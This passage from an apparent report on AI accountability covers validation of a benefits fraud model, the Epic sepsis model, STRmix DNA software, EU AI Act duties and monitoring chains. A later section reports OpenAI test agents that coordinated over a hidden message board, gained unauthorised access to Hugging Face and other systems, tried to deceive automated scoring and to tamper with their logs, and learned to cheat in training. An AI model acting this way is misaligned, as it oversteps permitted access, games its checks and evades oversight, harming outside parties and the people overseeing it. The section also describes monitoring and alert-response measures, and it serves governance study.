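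Anyone can then confirm that the agency chose its rule before it saw her claim. If every decision refers to the same A, the agency also used the same rule for everyone. The proofs can also show some other properties, for example that a score would have been the same if the claimant's recorded gender were different.

Rules that involve chance need an extra step. An agency that picks claims at random for inspection could rerun the draw until it got the names it wanted, and the result would still look random. Kroll and colleagues would require the agency to derive its random choices from a recorded starting value, built partly from numbers it does not control. Their worked example is the US State Department's lottery, which awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year.

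The agency could still refuse to open a commitment, or could have sealed meaningless data in it. Either would be obvious misconduct, but the tribunal would not know what the agency was hiding. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the methods can also be inefficient for some applications.

A more serious limitation is that the claimant's case would pass every check. The data in B include both wage returns, and the rule in A flags a person whose income appears to double. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a policy good, and that software can match its specification perfectly even when the specification is unlawful. In a published reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) made the related point that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. The duplicate return also arose outside the code, between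 two payroll firms. The scheme would give the claimant proof of exactly which data the agency relied on, and she could use it to point out the mistake herself.

Computer security researchers sometimes use "accountability" to mean a property that a scheme like this can have by itself. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, developed an automated way to check protocols for this property and applied it to several, including Kroll's. Under their definition, a protocol provides accountability if it can identify every party that departs from it and thereby causes a security violation. An agency that follows the protocol exactly but stops an innocent person's rent money has not misbehaved under this definition. The definition suits security engineering but is much narrower than Bovens's, because it leaves out whether the agency was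 justified.

### A million claims

Test results can be as exact as a cryptographic proof and leave the same kind of question open. Suppose the fraud model scores a million claims, 1 per cent of them fraudulent. It catches 90 per cent of the fraud and flags 2 per cent of the honest claims.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
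| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 31 per cent of the flags are correct, even though the model is right about 97.9 per cent of all claims. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a lot of people. (A model that never flagged anyone would be right 99 per cent of the time.)

Engineers therefore need to validate a model on the population it will be used on. Suppose the vendor tested it on 5,000 closed cases, half of them fraudulent. At the same error rates, the model would flag 2,250 fraudulent cases and 50 honest ones, and the vendor could truthfully report that 98 per cent of its flags were correct. That figure would mislead a buyer who planned to use the model on ordinary claims, where a much smaller share of its flags would be correct.

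The test would also leave some uncertainty about the error rate. Fifty wrong flags among 2,500 honest cases are compatible with a true rate of about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, or roughly 14,000 to 25,000 people across a million claims. A larger test would narrow this range.

No test, however large, can establish that wrongly flagging 19,800 people is acceptable. Suppose that a stricter threshold would catch 70 per cent of the fraud and flag 0.5 per cent of honest claims, producing 7,000 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones. Compared with the original setting, 14,850 fewer honest people would be flagged and 2,000 more frauds would go undetected. The vendor's engineers can describe both settings precisely, but choosing between them means deciding whether catching one more fraudster is worth putting about seven honest people under suspicion, which is a question for law and politics rather than engineering.

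The harm also depends on what happens after a flag. If each caseworker clears sixty flags a day, the agency needs 480 days of caseworker time to clear all 28,800. At six a day it needs 4,800, but the caseworkers would have a much better chance of noticing that two firms had filed the same wages. The test report doesn't cover who may choose the pace of review or who has to answer to the people wrongly flagged. A good specification could at least record who accepted the 2 per cent error rate, when, and on what grounds.

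### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

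In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and others tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent, so it missed two-thirds of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer and colleagues cite the 33 and 12 per cent figures as grounds for testing the model in other hospitals and settings.

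Pooled data support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with a total sample of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between sites, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests have ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

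Wong later joined a larger group to test the model's replacement. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons for the original discrepancy. One is that the first model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion. Epic had also compared the model's predictions with labels that did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

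Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed the earlier methodological concerns and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and later results support those figures. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients.

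The new version still raises many false alarms. The researchers set the threshold at each site so the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the original. The threshold score ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. All four sites had tuned the model first. The study did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

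This is a fairly good record for engineering as a source of evidence. Outsiders measured the same quantity as the developer on new patients, found a problem, and later confirmed that the developer had largely fixed it. But they could not make anyone act on the results. Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly install such tools without validating them locally. By August 2025, 95 organisations covering 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

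*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the model among several cases of an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI. Agyei means that it is often unclear who has to validate, monitor and correct these systems, not that no law applies. A patient whose sepsis the original model missed could use the Michigan study to show that the model was weak, but not to show whether Epic or the hospital should have replaced it.

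### Validation that complied with its standard

Developers and deployers who choose their own tests can choose easy ones, and the usual remedy is an agreed standard for validation. Forensic laboratories in the United States have had such a standard since 2020 for probabilistic genotyping software, which analyses DNA samples that may contain material from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the DNA evidence is if the defendant contributed to the sample than if someone else did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

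The standard, ASB 018, covers the tests that a laboratory must run before it uses the software in casework. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared the standard with five validation reports on STRmix, totalling more than 280 pages, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They listed every "shall" requirement in the standard, read each one as permissively as they could, and looked in each report for a passage that might satisfy it. Then they worked out what the standard was meant to achieve and compared the reports with that.

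All five reports could pass as compliant, and all five fell short of the standard's goals. Jin and colleagues found problems at every stage:

- Human input. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can ruin the result. In one New York study, users underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories avoided this source of error in their tests by giving the software the true number.
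- Pass marks. The reports generally did not say in advance what would count as acceptable performance. Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected".
- Sample size. To test whether repeated runs give similar answers, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York's later study used eight samples of varying complexity. Neither explained why its number was sufficient.
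- Limits on use. No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of DNA sample. One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".
- Documentation. The reports often left out details of the samples that an outside expert would need to check the conclusions.

Jin and colleagues trace much of this to the wording of the standard. It directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which a laboratory can do without measuring either. It defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications" but never requires anyone to write them down, so a test may have no criterion for failure.

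The study has limits. The researchers found only five reports in the public repository they searched, although STRmix's makers count 91 American laboratories among their users. Only Maryland's report claimed to follow ASB 018, and three of the others were finished before the standard existed. Official assessors might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the five authors often testify as experts in criminal cases involving DNA software, so they know the subject well but also have a professional stake in it. None of this undermines the main finding, which is about what the standard allows. If reports written before the standard already complied with it, the standard did not require those laboratories to change much.

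A laboratory's documentation matters because judges rely on it. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. The courts used engineering evidence as they should, by enforcing a limit the laboratory had stated. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with ASB 018 and similar guidelines as a reason to admit its results. A weak standard can therefore do more harm than no standard if a judge takes compliance as a sign of quality and asks fewer questions.

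### Broader ideas of rigour

The sepsis and DNA tests would probably have looked rigorous to someone who checked only the arithmetic. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and Balayn, 2025) argues that AI researchers and practitioners mostly understand rigour this way, as the correct application of mathematical, statistical or computational methods, and that this has contributed to overblown claims about what AI can do. The paper proposes six kinds of rigour, shown here with questions someone might ask about the fraud model.

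| Kind of rigour | What it concerns | A question about the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological | Whether the methods are sound and correctly applied | Did the vendor calculate the error rates properly? |
| Epistemic | What background knowledge informs the choice of work | Did anyone ask caseworkers how often employers file twice? |
| Normative | How norms, standards and beliefs influence the work | Who decided how many wrong flags one caught fraud is worth? |
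| Conceptual | How clearly the work defines its concepts | Does "fraud" mean a proven offence, or a flag that a caseworker confirmed? |
| Reporting | What people report, and how | Does the test report give the number of honest people flagged? |
| Interpretative | How well the evidence supports the conclusions | Do results on closed cases justify claims about new ones? |

The caseworker confirmed the claimant's flag, so if "fraud" means a confirmed flag, her file may be used as an example of fraud in the data for the next version of the model. The vendor could then test that version flawlessly and still record an error whenever it cleared someone like her.

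*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides rigour differently, into conceptual, epistemic and operational kinds, and argues that operational rigour dominates modern deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. This would help explain how developers can build such capable systems with a limited understanding of how or why they work. In this paper, epistemic rigour concerns establishing scientific knowledge, whereas for Olteanu and colleagues it concerns the background knowledge that people bring to the choice of problem.

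An engineer might object that Olteanu's list stretches "rigour" to include ethical and political questions that engineers have no special competence to decide. That objection to normative rigour is fair if it means that engineers should choose the values, but less so if it means that they should write down the values they have assumed, so that somebody with the authority to change them can do so. Olteanu and colleagues have written a position paper, and researchers would still have to test whether teams that adopt the broader view build better systems.

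### How much a forum needs the engineers

The best argument for engineering practice is that without it no forum could establish what happened. A tribunal cannot examine a version of the model that the vendor has overwritten, or question the person who approved a threshold if nobody recorded the approval. Kroll similarly argues that an overseer has to connect conduct to consequences, and needs trustworthy evidence of the conduct to do so.

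Taken literally, the argument is slightly too strong, because people outside a company can often show that a system caused harm by looking at its output. The claimant could prove the agency's mistake with two payslips and a letter from her employer. The Michigan researchers needed the sepsis model's scores and the hospital's patient records, but not Epic's code. However, outsiders usually need the company's own records to find out why the harm happened, who knew about the risk, and how many others were affected.

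Cooper and colleagues argue that standards of care, the practices a profession expects of sound work, make expectations concrete and give critics a baseline for judging departures from them. But such standards "do not guarantee accountability on their own". Kroll, who has done much to develop the engineering tools, agrees, writing that records do little for accountability if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them. Engineering practice can still provide evidence that a forum needs, even though it does not ensure that a forum exists.

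Good records can also count against the people who keep them. A vendor that documents a 2 per cent error rate, and the meeting at which its managers discussed it, gives the claimant's lawyer evidence to use. If forums treat that vendor no differently from one that wrote nothing down, careful engineers will be worse off than careless ones. Kroll and colleagues point to a partial remedy in American federal litigation, where the court may presume that electronic records were unfavourable to a party that deliberately destroyed them to keep them from the other side. This rule does not cover records that were never made, so the duty to keep records has to come from elsewhere, such as a statute or the agency's purchase contract.

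## Monitoring and the duty to act on it

Test reports and decision records mostly help a forum after something has gone wrong. Monitoring can also reveal a mistake while there is still time to correct it, but this only helps if somebody acts on the warning.

In the benefits case, a warning about the claimant's file would have to pass through six stages. The system records that two firms filed wages for the same month, and a check detects the duplicate. A member of staff reviews the alert and escalates it to someone with the power to restart the claimant's payments or change the rule. That person decides what to do. The agency then discloses the problem to outsiders who need to know, such as an ombudsman or other claimants whose employers changed payroll firms.

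Her warning never got past the first stage, because the agency recorded both wage returns but its dashboard did not look for duplicates.

### How warnings get lost

Suppose the agency buys a better monitor, the model wrongly flags 1,000 honest claimants over a year, and the monitor records every case.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 100% | 1,000 |
| Detected | 90% | 900 |
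| Reviewed | 20% | 180 |
| Escalated | 50% | 90 |
| Acted on | 50% | 45 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a monitor that detects 90 per cent of wrongful flags, but the agency acts in 4.5 per cent of cases. A perfect detector would raise the number of people helped from 45 to 50. If staff reviewed every alert and nothing else changed, the number would rise to 225.

The calculation is a little unfair to the agency because it treats every warning alike. Staff who review the worst cases first might catch nearly all the serious ones, though only if the alerts show which cases are serious. One escalated case can also be enough if the person who receives it corrects the rule about duplicate wages rather than just that file. But the table leaves out false alarms, which take up the same reviewers' time. A more sensitive detector usually produces more false alarms, so it can reduce the share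 of real problems that anyone reviews.

Recording and detection are mostly technical, although somebody has to choose what to record and what counts as a problem. Review is partly technical, since software can sort and rank alerts, but someone must be assigned to read them. Escalation, decision and disclosure depend mainly on duties. Staff need to know what they must pass on and to whom, someone needs the authority to stop the system, and the organisation must be obliged to tell outsiders. Software can automate part of the decision by shutting the system down, but a person has to authorise that in advance and accept that some shutdowns will be unnecessary.

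### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties at most of these stages for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, so the fraud model would probably qualify.

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The vendor and the agency must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The vendor must also actively collect and analyse data on how the model performs in use and check that it still complies with the law, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The agency must monitor the model according to the vendor's instructions.

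The Act's rules for deployers are the closest it comes to a general duty to act. If the agency has reason to think the model, used as instructed, puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell both the vendor and the authority that supervises such products.

Vendors must report serious incidents to the same kind of authority. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement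 or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

One claimant's lost rent money would be reportable only if stopping it breached one of those fundamental-rights obligations, and the report would go to the authority rather than to her. The deadline runs from the day the vendor becomes aware of the incident, so a vendor that leaves four-fifths of its alerts unread may never trigger the deadline for most of them.

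These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The articles on post-market monitoring and serious incidents cover only systems that those rules class as high-risk, so in practice they are delayed too. Until then, any duty on the agency to monitor its fraud model would have to come from another source, such as data protection law or its contract with the vendor. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

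### Traces of monitoring in public incidents

Before these duties took effect, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that organisations were already meeting them. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with monitoring.

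They then used software to code the incidents against provisions of the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation (GDPR), and of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The software searched the reports for words suggesting that someone had monitored, reported, corrected or withdrawn the system.

In 77.1 per cent of incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act describes. Where the duty to report serious incidents would have applied, it found no evidence of a report in 82.9 per cent of incidents. Organisations eventually recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 per cent of incidents, though typically after the harm and under outside pressure.

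Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two groups. They classed 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring provision, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others.

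That gap is much less impressive than it looks, because the software counted how an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring, so incidents that monitoring had detected were bound to score well. On the NIST framework the gap was 95.8 against 58.1 per cent. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, 24 is also a small number, and organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways.

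The term "non-compliance" can also mislead, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply to any of these incidents and many of the organisations had no reason to mention monitoring to a reporter. Companies seldom publicise the failures they find and fix, so the database cannot show how often monitoring works.

The study does support the more modest conclusion that outsiders usually can't tell from public sources whether anyone was monitoring a system that failed. GDPR applied to 219 of the incidents, and for 92.2 per cent of those, the public reports had too little detail to reach a verdict. Someone in the claimant's position would need a right to see the agency's records.

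### How record-keeping changes the work it records

Even with that right, she might find that the records describe the agency's work badly. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside organisations when they start keeping records so that others can hold them to account. It builds on the work of Philip Agre, who in 1993 used "capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it.

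An organisation first decides which parts of an activity to represent as data. It then changes the work so that people produce those data, and people adjust to being measured. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of software that tracks office attendance through entry badges. Managers can learn from these records when badges were scanned, but less about who was working. Some employees responded to the tracking by "coffee badging", or coming in just long enough to register. Amazon then redefined an office visit as one of at least two hours, which meant more tracking.

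The same could easily happen to human oversight at the benefits agency. Suppose an auditor asks for proof that caseworkers check each flag, and the agency adds a box marked "income verified". A caseworker who clears sixty flags in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and soon ticks the box out of habit. The auditor then sees a perfect record of checks. Records of when the caseworker opened and closed each file would be more informative, because the agency did not design them to make its oversight look good.

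Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Most (87 per cent) said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. The most common purpose, which 74 per cent mentioned, was to monitor or improve performance. Only 11 per cent said that anyone outside the organisation had queried or challenged their records.

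Fifty-eight people said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was for the better. One said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people altering large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit.

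The survey can't establish how common such evasion is. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, most had five years' experience or less, and each described an organisation from one position inside it. Colleagues who falsify records also presumably try to hide it. The survey does show that an overseer should check records against something else, for example by re-examining a sample of the original files.

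### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, taking many steps without human direction. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks, though press reports often described the models as having gone rogue. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, describes four occasions on which its staff or security tools detected a problem.

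| Date | What staff or tools noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A shared service failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
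| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | They stopped the tests and linked them to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

The main intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face discovered it independently and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents might be responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

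The first three warnings failed at different stages. The one in late May was apparently not escalated far enough. One team saw the message board then, but the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July did not know about it or understand why communication between the agents mattered. On 27 June the tool detected the activity, responders reviewed it correctly, and someone decided to carry on. That decision may have been defensible given what they knew, since the test measured hacking ability and some suspicious activity was expected. On 5 July staff acted on the broken service but not on the behaviour that had broken it.

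Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, attributes part of this to each group seeing a different problem. A researcher reading a transcript would see odd model behaviour, security staff would see suspicious network traffic, and whoever ran the service would see a fault. This resembles the failure examined in the Ariane 5 inquiry, where any of several groups of engineers could have caught the error.

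Singh also compares the restart with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people at NASA had come to accept technical problems by repeatedly judging each risk manageable, and that every decision to proceed made the next one easier. Singh recommends that a safety team with the power to refuse a restart first consider the findings of research and security staff together, and that the company record its reasons.

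### What employees say they told executives

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but that it needed to improve faster.

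The newspaper saw the emails, so there is little doubt that the employees raised the issue, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on their word. Their concern was about monitoring in general rather than this particular breach, but it was well founded, since OpenAI later said that its monitors for reading models' reasoning had not been running on the tests in question. If the account is right, the warning passed every stage up to the decision, which was then made on the basis of the release schedule, so better software would not have helped.

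Escalation also depends on whether employees think it is safe. Huo reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (October 2026) that three safety staff believed OpenAI had fired them for being outspoken. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, that the firings and the way OpenAI communicated them had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the reasons, staff who can't tell which conversations could get them fired will probably pass on fewer warnings.

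### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and locked away the model mainly responsible. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary accompanying the technical report, describes changes at several stages of the chain.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines the reasoning a model writes as it works, when its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It says this monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible but may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it after the breach and had used hindsight in its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the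 test continue.

The new rules for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. When a severe alert arrives, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes uncertainty a reason to stop, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also specifying who can halt a test and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

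These changes are sensible and go well beyond adding another dashboard. But OpenAI set these rules for itself and can relax them under the same pressure to release models on time. The EU's high-risk rules would not have applied even if they had been in force, because the Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market. It is less clear how far the separate incident duty for general-purpose models applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

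The two documents OpenAI published in August differ on a point that would matter to an accountability forum. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". The summary's wording goes beyond the report's description of a missed opportunity and comes close to admitting that the company fell short of a standard. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company, so the choice of verb may have consequences.

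### What the records could reconstruct

A defender of monitoring could reply that nobody would know most of this without it. The alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. When its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, the two companies could compare findings and establish that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI then used its logs to trace the agents' activity back to April. It also reviewed old training records and found that agents had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe systems they were not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. It is now changing the training accordingly.

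The records also allowed outsiders to check part of what had happened. OpenAI gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. They also found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scoring of their test worked so that they could deceive it. Many people had believed the agents were looking for the test's answers, but the agents could already produce those. METR called OpenAI's cooperation an "excellent precedent".

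Some agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders used. If that is right, those logs met Kroll's requirement that records be unaltered.

The reply is strong but incomplete. Monitoring allowed OpenAI to give a detailed account, and the company deserves credit for publishing much of it, including facts that embarrassed it. But the account is far more detailed about the agents than about the people. Readers can follow an agent's reasoning as it decides whether to join an attack, but OpenAI has not published the reasoning of the staff who let the test continue on 27 June. A team saw the message board in May, and OpenAI has not said whom that team told. Forlini notes that the report also omits the exact instructions researchers gave the agents.

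In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the processes that had shaped its response. The outside researchers could not provide the missing explanation, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. All four warnings in the table fall outside those dates.

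## Responsible AI programmes from the inside

Many companies rely on a responsible AI programme to act on warnings. The programme consists of the staff, rules, reviews and tools they use to try to carry out their AI principles. Much of its work happens before a release, while a fault is still fairly easy to fix and has not yet hurt anyone.

### One release

Suppose the vendor in the benefits case has such a programme and plans to release a second version of its fraud model on 1 June.

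1. Intake. The product team fills in a form saying what the model does, who will use it and whom it will affect. Because the model can lead an agency to stop someone's benefits, the programme requires a full review instead of a short checklist.
2. Impact review. A reviewer considers whom the model might harm and how. Two caseworkers tell her that employers sometimes file the same wages twice.
3. Testing. Engineers run the model on 500 honest past claims with duplicate returns, and it flags 200 of them.
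4. Sign-off. The reviewer refuses to approve the release until the model can recognise duplicates, which would take six weeks.
5. Exception. The product director has promised the agency a June launch and asks a vice-president to overrule her. The vice-president grants a 90-day exception, on condition that caseworkers look for duplicates by hand.
6. Launch. The model goes live on 1 June. By 30 August, somebody should check that the caseworkers are doing this and that the engineers have finished the fix.

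The programme found the duplicate-wage problem before the new version flagged anyone, which neither the vendor's first test report nor the agency's dashboard did. But someone senior overruled the reviewer's refusal. The condition will also do little if caseworkers still have eight minutes for each file, and if nobody notices when the exception expires, the model will keep running as before.

An outsider would learn most from the written exception. It shows that the vice-president knew the model flagged 40 per cent of honest claimants with duplicate returns, and accepted this for three months to keep a delivery date. A tribunal with that document could ask a named person to justify the choice. Without it, the tribunal might hear only the true statement that every release goes through a six-stage review.

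### An internal audit, stage by stage

The reviewer found the problem because she happened to ask the right caseworkers. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more systematic method, in which a dedicated team of employees audits a product against the company's own principles before launch. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The method is called SMACTR, after its five stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

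| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it could affect | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start listing ways the product could fail | Map of the people involved, system overview, interview findings, failure analysis |
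| Artifact collection | Gather the records that development should have produced | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results, chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report |

Several of these documents come from older industries. Aerospace engineers use failure analysis to list how each part of a design could go wrong and what would follow. Makers of medical devices must keep a design history file, which shows how they developed a product and checked its risks. Model cards and datasheets are newer. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet describes where the data came from. If the product team never wrote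 them, the auditors may require the team to do so or may write them instead.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with two invented clients of a consultancy. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors find that the booth may work badly for autistic people and for people whose cultures treat smiling differently. They suggest training on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a missed case could mean a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. The audit may lead the company to delay or cancel this project.

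The main advantage of an internal audit over an outside one is access. Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders can often test only a model's outputs, and usually after it has affected people, whereas employees can examine the training data and interview the engineers. For the fraud model, the mapping interviews would be the natural place to learn about employers who file twice.

The method has several limits, most of which its designers state. Internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and Raji and colleagues warn that audits could become reputation management. They note that in industries where internal audits have worked well, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, regulation also requires other checks. They don't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit, and they leave open how equal a model's error rates must be to count as fair. The audit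 "can inform" a decision to abandon a product, but somebody else makes that decision, so a vice-president could read an excellent audit of the fraud model and still grant the same exception.

### What 161 studies found

SMACTR describes how a careful company might work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies actually do by reviewing 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build, design or manage AI products. The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and other databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The search ran to August 2025, and the earliest paper they found was from 2019. Two of the researchers annotated the papers, and the whole group then sorted the findings into themes.

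Interviews are the most common method in this research. The review counts 106 interview studies, with an average of 27 participants, along with 28 surveys and 26 sets of workshops. Only two studies used controlled experiments. The review gives the share of studies that included Americans as about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another, but only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

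Deng and colleagues report that companies' practices have improved. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Those who found bias often did so by accident, and informal fairness checks sometimes began as conversations at the water cooler. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated staff, regular fairness tests, formal review committees and records of problems that users report. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

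Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, and those who agree to an interview about responsible AI in 2024 may be unusually keen on it. A follow-up study by Vaast in the review is more convincing on attitudes because it draws on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that even staff assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked the results that made the model look fair. More than 120 papers also mentioned that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams were understaffed, had to fit their checks into someone else's launch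 schedule, and met resistance when a check might delay the launch. Over 100 papers found that the available guidance and tools were too general for the product. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies.

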